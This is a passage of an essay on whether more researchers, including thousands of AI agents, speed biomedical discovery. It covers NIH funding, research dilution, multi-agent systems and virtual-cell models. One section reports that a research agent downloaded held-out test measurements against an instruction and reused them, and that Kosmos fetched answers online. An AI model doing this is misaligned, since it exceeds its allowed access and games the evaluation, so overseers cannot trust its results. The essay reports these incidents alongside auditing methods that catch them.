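The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities put up buildings and hired scientists, who applied for their own grants. After 2003 the budget stopped keeping up with costs, while applications kept rising. The share of applications the NIH funded fell from about 30% to about 20% by 2006.

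The country had gained researchers faster than money for their experiments, and millions of AI researchers could cause a more severe version of the same imbalance. The doubling's effect on discovery is much harder to determine, because every field got more money at once, which left no comparison group. Cancer death rates kept falling at roughly the same pace, with no acceleration that anyone could confidently attribute to the extra money.

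Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. Panels of scientists score the applications in their field, and the NIH converts each score into a rank within the panel. Its institutes, which mostly cover particular groups of diseases, then fund their highest-ranked applications until the money runs out. One proposal can therefore be funded while an equally good one is rejected because it faced different competition, so some areas of research get more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise.

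Azoulay and colleagues linked this funding to later patents through the papers those patents cited. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, or 2.7 in the version they published in 2019. Ouellette (2018) stressed in her review, *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, that they found no measurable "crowding out", in which public money replaces money that companies would have spent on research anyway. She was less sure about the total return, because some patents cite papers that had no real influence on them, and companies also use research they never cite.

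The NIH's extra $13 billion or so a year would have produced about 3,000 more patents annually at a rate of 2.3 per $10 million. But that rate comes from small differences in funding between research areas, and later increases in the budget may have produced fewer patents per dollar than earlier ones.

Useful results also came from research with no practical aim. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Azoulay, Li and Sampat, 2017) followed more than 365,000 NIH grants and found that just over 8% led directly to a patent. Grants for basic and applied research led to patents about equally often. This fits Amodei's view that much of the gain would come from basic discoveries, though turning a patent into a treatment takes much more work.

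A 1% increase in local funding for research on a disease cut local deaths from that disease by an average of 0.22%, according to *1 percent increase in local biomedical research publications reduces communitys related mortality* (2022), a summary from ITIF, a US technology think tank. If that ratio held for much larger increases, ten times the funding would cut deaths by about 40%, compared with the 95% Amodei forecasts for cancer. The ratio could be too low because it leaves out patients elsewhere who benefit from the same discoveries, or too high because places that attract research money may also attract better doctors.

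The economist Frank Lichtenberg (2018) compared cancer types in the United States between 1999 and 2013. Deaths before age 75 fell more for cancers on which scientists had published more grant-supported papers 9 to 15 years earlier. If this delay is typical, most of the health benefits of a surge in research would arrive after Amodei's 5 to 10 years. AI might shorten the delay, but part of it is the time trials take.

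### Losing scientists and losing laboratories

Grants pay for both people and laboratories, so none of these estimates isolates the effect of adding people. Evidence from German universities comes closer, because they lost staff and buildings in separate events. From 1933 the Nazi government expelled more than 1,000 academics, most of them because they were Jewish or because of their politics. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university science buildings.

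*Bombs, Brains, and Science*, an online account of research on the two events, puts the losses at 15% of physicists, 14% of chemists and almost 19% of mathematicians. The expelled physicists had written 24% of their field's papers in top journals and received 64% of the citations.

The economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that had lost different shares of their scientists and buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the loss of buildings, but the effect of losing scientists lasted for decades.

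This is some of the best historical evidence that skilled people matter more than facilities. It supports Amodei's emphasis on exceptional researchers and, less directly, his expectation that adding many of them would help. But Waldinger studied physics, chemistry and mathematics, and mathematicians have little need for laboratories. Universities could also rebuild a bombed laboratory within a few years, whereas observing a drug's effects over twenty years takes twenty years, regardless of funding.

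### Crowded fields

A larger workforce writes more papers, and people can read only so many. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were also less likely to displace the older papers they built on, as measured by whether later authors cited the new paper without citing the older ones.

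Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers, and that a promising idea struggles to gain attention gradually because so many others appear at the same time. But their evidence is a correlation, and large fields may be older ones that have already made their main discoveries. Citations measure attention, so a field could make progress that its citations don't show.

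AI researchers could read every paper in a field, which would solve part of this problem. They might have given Mojica's CRISPR paper, which four journals rejected, a careful reading sooner. But millions of AI researchers could also worsen the crowding by writing far more papers, just as they could add to the backlog of untested hypotheses.

### A larger workforce of lower average ability

The share of American workers who do research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that this expansion lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%. The higher figure covers 1960 to 2021. The lower one comes from a version of their model that treats immigrants and US-born workers separately and starts in 1970.

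No long-running survey measures research ability, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. Researchers' earnings had become more unequal as more people went to college, as one would expect if the newcomers were less able on average than the people who would have gone to college anyway. Ekerdt and Wu also followed individuals over time and found that people who left research had been earning less than those who stayed. This suggests that researchers who are close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher. They then built a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to do research, partly based on their abilities, and fitted it to the data.

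Nearly all of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from the growth of college education. The share of graduates who went into research shrank, which by itself would have raised that average slightly.

Other data support this conclusion. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations per year of patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for when the patents were granted. Young Americans who went into science and engineering also had lower and more varied test scores in a survey that began in 1997 than in one that began in 1979, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. In an earlier draft, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) cite a Danish study that found the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the government added doctoral places in 2002.

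The estimate has weaknesses. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the newer inventors may have had less experience or suffered from the burden of knowledge. The main result is also most sensitive to changes in the spread of pay. If employers simply began paying their best people more, the model could wrongly show a fall in average ability. The estimate covers all American research, and biology could differ.

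In their 2024 draft, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49%. If that is roughly right, human research effort has grown much less than a headcount suggests. A threefold rise in the share of workers doing research would amount to only about 1.5 times as much research per worker, adjusted for ability. Adding copies of an AI model doesn't lower average ability, so the disappointing returns from hiring more people may understate what AI would do.

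Ekerdt and Wu regard the dilution as temporary, because it ends once the research workforce stops growing as a share of all workers. Economists who attribute the whole fall in productivity to ideas getting harder to find will therefore underestimate long-run growth. In the 2024 draft, correcting for this raised predicted long-run growth in income per person by a factor of 1.85.

But dilution can explain only part of the decline in drug research. A 53% fall in ability would make the average researcher about 2.1 times less productive, while Eroom's law describes a fall of about a hundredfold, so nearly fiftyfold would remain unexplained. The data from Bloom and colleagues show a smaller decline, with approvals per researcher falling fivefold. If drug researchers' ability fell by 37% after 1970, about threefold of that decline would remain. Hiring weaker researchers also does not remove the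 strong ones. Total effort still rose after the correction for ability, so dilution cannot explain why progress failed to speed up at all.

### What else made research less productive

Harder problems are the most likely explanation for the rest. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in computer chips and crops as well as medicine, and drug regulation can't explain the fall in chips. AI researchers would face the same hard problems, but enough good AI researchers could still solve them sooner than people would.

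Regulation and cheap generics would limit AI in a different way. Even if a million AI researchers proposed excellent new drugs for high blood pressure, companies might see little point in paying for the trials. The same researchers should be more valuable where no good treatment exists, such as in Alzheimer's disease. But competition from old drugs does not explain why companies have failed in Alzheimer's for decades, since the market is enormous and no cheap drug stops the disease.

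Poor laboratory models explain them better. According to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*, Scannell has recently concentrated on the predictive validity of companies' tests and disease models, which may be the main bottleneck in drug research. He and Bosley had already built their screening model around this idea. Predictive validity may also be connected to the problem of generics. Where laboratory tests predicted results in patients well, as with many infections, companies found good drugs, which later became cheap. Research then moved to diseases whose tests predict badly. On this account, drug research would become less productive even if scientists were as able as ever and plenty of drugs remained undiscovered.

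AI researchers who only proposed more compounds for the existing tests would then repeat what the industry did between 1950 and 2010, when cheaper chemistry and screening failed to stop the decline. Building better tests would be far more valuable. But researchers would have to check any new test for Alzheimer's drugs against results in patients, and so far they have had few successful drugs to compare it with.

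## Tests of many AI agents working on existing data

The evidence so far comes from human researchers, who need training, salaries and laboratories. In 2026, several groups tested something closer to Amodei's proposal by running hundreds or thousands of AI agents as researchers on existing biological data. These tests didn't require growing cells or waiting for mice to age, so they show extra thinking under the conditions where it is most likely to help.

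### One agent for each gene

The most direct test used the mouse-brain atlas, in which Shi and colleagues had switched off 1,947 genes and recorded how neurons responded. PerturbAI, the company that released the atlas, worked with OpenAI and Scripps Research to look for leads in it. They described the project in October 2026 in a preprint and in OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*.

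The partners ran 1,946 copies of an OpenAI model called GPT-Rosalind as agents and gave each one a switched-off gene to study (Antipov, 2026, *Тысячи ИИ-агентов OpenAI за 32 минуты перелопатили данные миллионов клеток мозга*). Each agent examined how the activity of other genes had changed, searched for papers that might explain the changes, and wrote a report proposing a mechanism. A program then merged the reports into one map, where biologists could compare genes, cell responses and possible mechanisms.

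All this took 32 minutes. The partners projected that one person going through the genes and papers in turn would need months to a year. They based this on an assumed reviewing time for each gene and each paper and did not time anyone, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026).

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the top of that range allows a person roughly an hour per gene. If all 1,946 agents were busy for the full 32 minutes, they worked about 1,040 hours in total. On these figures, an agent may not have been much faster than the imagined biologist, and most of the gain came from working in parallel. The task suited parallel work because no agent had to wait for another's report.

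The partners also compared this system with a single agent. In the largest workload, the many-agent system cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. Biologists judged 20 matched pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), the criteria included how new an explanation was, how well the evidence supported it and how much it deserved a follow-up. The biologists preferred the many-agent version in 45 of 60 judgments and the single agent's in 10, with 5 ties.

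These are preferences, and an explanation can be wrong even if it is new and well referenced. The sample was also small, with an average of three judgments per pair. The test compared 1,946 agents with one, so it doesn't show whether 200 agents with ten genes each would have done as well.

The best-known lead concerns *Dctn1*, a gene that helps move material inside neurons. Mutations in it can cause a rare brain disease with Parkinson's-like symptoms. When Shi and colleagues switched the gene off, genes for making cholesterol became more active. The agents connected this result with earlier papers on how cells transport cholesterol, and proposed that neurons make more cholesterol when they can no longer distribute it properly.

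In the atlas, switching off *Dctn1* raised the activity of the cholesterol genes, which supports the first half of this idea. The atlas does not show why this happens, and neurons might respond in the same way to many kinds of damage. It also contains measurements of RNA, not cholesterol. The partners suggest checking whether cholesterol ends up in the wrong places in neurons without *Dctn1*, and whether restoring its normal handling protects the cells.

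Another lead involved *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, two genes that help to control cell growth. Switching off either gene had similar effects in several groups of neurons. In the cerebellum, though, losing *Tsc2* changed the activity of dozens of genes that neurons use to signal to one another, while losing *Tsc1* did not have as strong an effect. This difference may matter for tuberous sclerosis, a disease that mutations in either gene can cause, because patients with *TSC2* mutations more often have problems in the cerebellum. But the guides may simply have cut *Tsc1* less often in those cells. As Antipov says, the agents narrowed down the questions for the next experiments and did not discover a new disease mechanism.

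爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026) describes a different kind of search, run by Anthropic. In 21 hours, 950 agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them down to 20 candidate systems. An agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats that looked like CRISPR beside one of these enzymes, in a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists had seen related enzymes before, but nobody had noticed the repeats or the unknown gene next to them. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Still, the agent did the job that Mojica did by hand in 2003, and its finding supports Amodei's view that existing data hold connections people have missed.

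### How other systems compare

Other groups have organized their agents differently, and some of them checked the results more strictly.

| System | How it organizes the work | Test on existing data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Many agents update a shared record over up to 12 hours | Scientists checked statements from its reports | 79.4% were accurate |
| Biomni | One agent with a large set of biomedical tools | Nine drug-discovery modelling tasks | Better than about 48% of human entries |
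| Virtual Biotech | A coordinator, specialists and a reviewer | 55,984 past clinical trials | Hypotheses for further testing |
| OpenScientist | An agent investigates questions that a scientist sets | Five case studies judged by experts | One model worked on hidden patient data |
| AutoScientists | Nine agents form their own teams | 24 biomedical modelling tasks | Better than about 74% of human entries |

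The clearest figures on how output grows with effort come from Kosmos, which Mitchener and colleagues introduced in 2025. They ran it in cycles of data analysis and literature search. The scientists who had supplied the questions reported that the number of valuable findings rose in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the maximum of 20 tested. These scientists estimated that a 20-cycle run was equivalent to about six months of their own work. This is some evidence against quickly diminishing returns, but 20 cycles is a short range, and the same scientists decided which findings were valuable.

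About a fifth of the statements were judged inaccurate. Kosmos was much weaker at interpreting results than at analysing data or summarizing papers, with only 57.9% of its interpretive statements judged accurate. For a lead such as the *Dctn1* idea, interpretation matters most.

Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a system of AI agents organized like a drug company. An agent acting as chief scientific officer agrees on a question with the user and assigns analyses to specialist agents. Another agent reviews their methods and claims, and can ask for more work. In the largest study, about 37,000 separate agents read individual clinical trials and finished in less than a week, as 爱范儿 reported. They found that a drug's progress through trials and its rate of side effects were related to how specific its target is to particular cell types.

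Few people would volunteer to read 56,000 trial records, so this work might never have happened without AI. The result is a correlation, however, and companies may pick cell-specific targets more often in diseases where trials tend to succeed anyway. Misread records could also affect the result. If the agents misread 2% of the records at random, about 1,100 trials would be wrong, which would mostly weaken the correlation, but misreading the same kind of record in the same way could create a false one.

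Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, report that their system, OpenScientist, completed analyses in minutes that would take people months. As with the atlas, the estimate of how long people would take comes from the developers. Their most convincing case is a model that used blood proteins to predict how long people would survive, because it also worked on a group of patients whose data the system had not seen. The same kind of test can't confirm a mechanism that OpenScientist proposed, which links tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, to a change in acidity inside lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste.

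### Teams against single agents

None of these comparisons shows how much adding agents helps when the number of experiments stays the same. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) comes closest. Its usual team has three agents that propose experiments and six that run them, all on the same underlying model. The experiments are computational, such as training a model to predict whether a molecule will harm the heart. Agents criticize one another's proposals before using any computing time on them, keep a list of dead ends, and regroup when a team stops making progress.

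Gao and colleagues tested their multi-agent system against a single-agent system, Autoresearch, on 24 tasks from BioML-Bench, a benchmark that ranks an agent's work against publicly submitted human entries. Both systems used the same model and had the same computing budget for experiments. On average, the multi-agent system beat 74.4% of the human entries and the single agent beat 66.1%. With only 24 tasks, the standard errors were 6 to 7 points, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

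The advantage also varied by field. In drug discovery the team averaged 64.5%, against 46.2% for Autoresearch and 47.9% for Biomni. In protein engineering the team and Autoresearch tied at 97.0%, presumably because there was little room left to improve.

In another comparison, the task was to improve the training of a small language model. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a level that Autoresearch reached in 65. Both systems then continued from the best version the team had found. The team made seven further improvements, while Autoresearch made none in 100 experiments.

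This is a small computational version of the test that Benjamin Jones proposed, in which researchers vary the amount of thinking and observe the effect. If nine agents did nine times as much thinking as one, the extra thinking replaced a little under half of the experiments. With equal weights on thinking and experiments, the constant-elasticity formula then gives an elasticity of about 0.5, the same value that Jones used. At that elasticity, even unlimited thinking could not replace more than half of the experiments. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one machine-learning task and nine agents may not do exactly nine times the thinking. But the result fits the view that better planning can save some experiments but not most of them.

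More agents do not always help. Gao and colleagues cite studies in which a group of agents did worse than its best member, and they attribute such results partly to poor coordination and weak checking.

### Whether a thousand copies count as a thousand researchers

Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. How much this matters depends on their task.

Suppose *n* agents all estimate the same thing, such as how likely a gene is to cause a disease, and a scientist averages their answers. Each answer has a random error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average is then

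*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the agents were independent, the average of *m* answers would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be just as accurate:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, *m* is 9.9, so a thousand copies would count as about ten researchers. Adding 999,000 more would hardly change that, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here.

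| Correlation | 10 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as | 1,000,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

These correlations are illustrative, and the true correlation between copies of one model working on the same data could be well above 0.1. Human experts are not independent either, because they read the same journals and attend the same conferences.

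The formula does not apply directly to the atlas, because each of the nearly 2,000 agents studied a different gene. But merging their reports can create a false pattern. If GPT-Rosalind overuses explanations that involve cholesterol, for example, the same explanation will turn up for many genes, and a biologist reading the atlas may mistake it for a pattern in the brain.

Correlation does much less harm when agents are searching for one very good idea. The best of *n* independent proposals is on average *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean, as in Scannell and Bosley's screening model. If the quality of the proposals has a correlation of *r*, this falls to √(1 − *r*) × *m*(*n*). For 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, it falls only from 3.24 to 3.07, which is what about 570 independent agents would achieve. But somebody still has to recognize the best proposal, and the agents are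 poor judges of that because correlation makes a panel of 1,000 only about as good as ten researchers.

A search also needs proposals that differ from one another. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four developers for new hypotheses extending each of 52 biology papers and 50 materials papers. By a measure that counts near-duplicates as one idea, ten hypotheses from one model on a single biology prompt amounted to only 2.6 distinct ideas. Asking ten models from several developers instead raised this to only 3.1. For materials, the same change raised it from 2.9 to 3.6.

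Bisht and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to the last stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to like familiar ideas, and Bisht and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this stage reduces the variety of a model's answers. Their experiment cannot show that this stage is the cause, because the models had also learned from much the same literature. Ten biologists might also propose overlapping extensions if they had all just read the same paper.

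A larger test comes from machine learning. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which 35 human laboratories let 936 agents work for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. On the topic they studied most, 20% of their core studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 90% of human papers. In separate trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader when they should have been exploring alternatives.

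The gap between 20% and 90% exaggerates the difference, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection. When two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' studies with ordinary human preprints, the human work scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the agents' work scored about two points higher for rigour. Most of the agents ran on Claude models, so the society of 936 may have had less variety than its size suggests.

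Human direction can add some of the missing variety. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had their system predict how mutations change a protein's function, once on its own and once with a single machine-learning scientist choosing the hypotheses. The scientist steered it towards a different kind of model, which did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. The median correlation with the measured effects rose modestly, from 0.531 to 0.551.

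### Errors that pass from step to step

Errors can spread during a long project. If a conclusion depends on three statements that are each 79.4% likely to be right, the accuracy rate in Kosmos's reports, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about half the time. A good researcher catches such errors by noticing when a later result contradicts an earlier one. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs. When evidence contradicted a belief, the agents revised it in only 26% of cases.

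Those rates will soon be out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that a weakness measured in one model is evidence about that model on that date. The same study found that the choice of model explained far more of the variation in success than the surrounding software did, which suggests that better models could reduce the problem.

Queen and colleagues describe a real error of this kind. While working on the protein task, their system downloaded the measurements meant for its final test, despite an instruction not to. It stored predictions based on them and reused these later. Judged by the final score alone, the model would have looked excellent. An auditing agent traced the stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the state saved before the download, blocked access to the data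 and reran the later rounds. Kosmos had also fetched the answers from the internet on this task, so the team left it out of the comparison.

To measure how well such auditing works, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from their system's report on an astronomy project and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditing agent with the full record of the work found nearly all of the altered claims and raised few false alarms, for an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.965 out of 1. With only the report, the score dropped to 0.268. Auditing agents did less well with the records Kosmos kept. They sometimes missed an altered figure because the correct one was deep in a notebook or because the data summary only pointed to another file.

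Auditing agents helped people as well. Eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a paper about the protein project. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who could also question an auditing agent found 3.5. The groups were tiny, but the difference was large. Such help matters because nobody can read tens of thousands of lines of an agent's code before every decision.

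The society of 936 agents provides a broader test of how well agents check research. Its journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. According to Maier, reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Checks that ran code were more decisive. An editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, and 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion.

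Agents were much worse at interpreting correct numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, agents treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server and described the result as a "collapse" in performance.

In all these cases, the auditors could check a claim against a file, so they can confirm that the *Dctn1* report describes the atlas correctly and that the papers it cites exist. They would not catch a mistaken measurement in the atlas itself or a plausible but false mechanism.

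### Why mathematics is different

Mathematicians can have a computer check an entire proof. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Finding the proof took 88 hours. Translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and checking it took another 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

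Having many copies of an AI is more useful when their answers are easy to check. A check can pick out the one good proof among thousands of failures, even if the copies are bad judges and most of their attempts are wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Math from OpenAI* that in October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt. The company reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. That is a very good success rate when a failed attempt uses only some computing time.

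Testing the agents' explanations in biology would take a lot of work. Suppose 9% of the 1,946 reports on the atlas contain a correct new explanation, and testing each report takes a scientist three months. Testing them all would take about 490 years of work and confirm about 175 explanations. A hundred scientists could finish in five years, which may be a good use of their time, but it would then matter little that the agents needed only 32 minutes. If the agents could rank the reports so that half of the correct ones were in the top tenth, scientists could test just that tenth and find about 88 correct explanations in 49 years of work. The most useful thing to know about the reports is therefore how well the agents can rank them, and the experts' preferences between pairs of reports don't measure that.

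*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where systems can generate and score huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost, and biomedicine, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". A test is only partially informative when its result has several possible explanations. For example, if scientists restored normal cholesterol handling in neurons without *Dctn1* and the cells still died, the idea might be wrong, or the treatment might have come too late or reached too few cells. A failed proof leaves no such doubt, because Lean identifies the step that does not follow.

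Gusev and Bernal Neira set agents to work on theoretical problems in optimization and physical science, and within weeks had more results than they could review in months. A computer had checked some of the proofs, but people still had to decide which results were new and worth having. Human judgement had become the bottleneck, even though the research involved no laboratory work.

Researchers can check some biological predictions at once by holding back part of a dataset, as Roberts and colleagues did with survival and Gao and colleagues did with their 24 tasks. Gao and colleagues' agents used such scores to improve a method for predicting the effects of mutations. They developed it on a single protein interaction, where its correlation with the measurements rose from 0.75 to 0.84. The same method then raised the average correlation across all 217 sets of measurements, each from an earlier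 experiment, from 0.657 to 0.700. Many agents can make steady progress on problems like this until the held-back measurements run out, provided that they do not find the answers first.

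## Tests of whether AI can predict experiments instead of running them

If a model could predict what a cell or a body would do, researchers could skip the experiment. Millions of AI researchers would no longer have to wait for the same laboratories, and they could quickly sort good ideas from bad ones, much as mathematicians can with Lean. Biology has one great success of this kind, in predicting the shapes of proteins. For whole cells, the best models of 2026 predict somewhat better than simple averages do, but they still depend heavily on past experiments.

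### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap. Finding the shape used to require growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, or freezing the protein and imaging it with an electron microscope, which could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms from the amino acid sequence.

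Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences, so they cannot tune their programs to the answers. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

The main score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many amino acids the prediction places close to their true positions. Researchers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best teams had scored around 40 or lower for a decade when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on such proteins, and its median across all the proteins was 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next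 best team's was nearly three times as large.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that other researchers had worked out in laboratories over half a century. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures. By 2020 it held about 170,000 in a common format, partly because journals required authors to deposit them. The archive's American managers put the cost of redoing one structure at very roughly $100,000, so redoing them all would cost about $17 billion.

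Comparing a protein across thousands of species provided more data. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes too, so the comparison gives hints about which parts of the protein lie close together. Predicting protein structure also suited machine learning unusually well because the sequence contains most of the information needed, the answer is usually a single set of coordinates, and predictions can be checked against measured structures.

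AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single shape for each protein, but many proteins switch between several shapes, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. It was not designed to predict how a single mutation would affect a protein. Later versions also predict how proteins bind to drugs, though less reliably. A drug company that knew the shape of every protein in the body would still have to find out which ones to block, and ideas about which protein to block often fail in phase II trials.

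### From proteins to cells

A "virtual cell" is a model meant to predict how a cell responds to a perturbation. The model usually receives the gene activity of untreated cells and the name of a gene that researchers will switch off or turn down. It then predicts the activity of every gene after that change. Researchers compare the predictions with measurements from experiments like the mouse-brain atlas.

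In *Beyond Representation*, Bunne and Regev (2026) argue for building such models because they could predict the results of the many combinations that laboratories cannot test. Regev heads research at the drug company Genentech and helped found the Human Cell Atlas. Cell models can learn by filling in hidden parts of a cell's profile, much as language models learned to write by filling in missing text.

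Prediction already works for some tasks. One model, trained on 2.2 million pairs of tissue images and RNA measurements, can estimate gene activity from an ordinary stained biopsy slide. For perturbations absent from a model's training data, Bunne and Regev report only "partial success", though they add that models "often match or exceed the accuracy of simpler predictive methods".

The task differs from AlphaFold's in ways that make it harder:

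| | Shape of a protein | Response of a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Amino-acid sequence | State of the untreated cells, and the perturbation |
| Answer | Usually one set of coordinates | Many cells' responses, which vary with cell type, dose and time |
| Quality of measurement | Precise | Noisy, since a common method captures only 5–20% of a cell's RNA |
| Public data | One archive in a common format | Datasets from many laboratories that use different methods |
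| Score | Distance from the measured positions | Disputed |

### The comparison with simple baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with forecasts simple enough to make in a spreadsheet. Five of the seven were foundation models, which their developers had first trained on data from large collections of mostly untreated cells.

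The first test was about pairs of genes. In an earlier experiment, researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. One baseline always predicted no change. The other added up the two separate effects, measured on a logarithmic scale:

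activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

Adding two genes' separate effects cannot reveal interactions between them, because the method assumes there are none. None of the models found interactions better than the forecast of no change, which amounts to predicting that any two effects cancel out, although the models should have had an advantage here. They seldom predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were seldom right when they did. The same two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the top predictions, whichever pair the researchers had perturbed.

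The second test used three other datasets and required predictions for genes that were not perturbed in the training data. The simplest baseline predicted, for every gene, the average response to all the training perturbations. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat it.

Predicting the average response can work well because many perturbations have similar effects, such as stress or slower growth. *Systema* (2025) found that averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from Pfizer, reported that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. Earlier claims of success had often relied on weaker comparisons. In tests on single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*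 (2023) compared GEARS, one of the seven models, with an older model, a network method and a prediction of no change, but not with the average response.

The best method in the second test was a linear model that used data on what perturbing each gene had done in a different cell line. The best forecasts for "unseen" genes therefore relied on experiments that had already perturbed those genes in other cells. Training on untreated cells helped only a little, as one would expect if observing undisturbed cells cannot show which gene drives which.

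### Whether the scores are fair

Some researchers reply that the usual scores hide useful information in the models' predictions. For example, suppose a perturbation either raises a gene's activity by one unit or lowers it by one, equally often. A model that always predicts a full unit of change and gets the direction right 60% of the time has an average squared error of 1.6. Always predicting no change gives an error of only 1, though that forecast contains no information. The model would have to get the direction right 75% of the time to match that error.

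A model that had learned the same things could reduce its error to 0.96 by predicting a change of only 0.2 units. So a model that has learned something may still score badly because it predicts changes that are too large, which its developers can fix.

But this cannot explain the whole result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried several other measures, including a correlation that does not penalize exaggerated predictions in the same way, and reached the same overall conclusion. They also asked the models' developers to check their code. The comparison was limited to four datasets, all from cell lines, and they did not remove perturbations that might have failed. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a later review, cites newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures, and describes the question as open.

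*Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026), from Turbine, a company that builds cell simulations, reports that correcting one bias in the measurements improved the models trained on them. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* says that developers test their models in so many ways that it is often hard to tell whether the field has progressed.

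### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up an annual contest as a shared test. For the first round, in 2025, the institute reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Teams received some of the results and predicted the rest.

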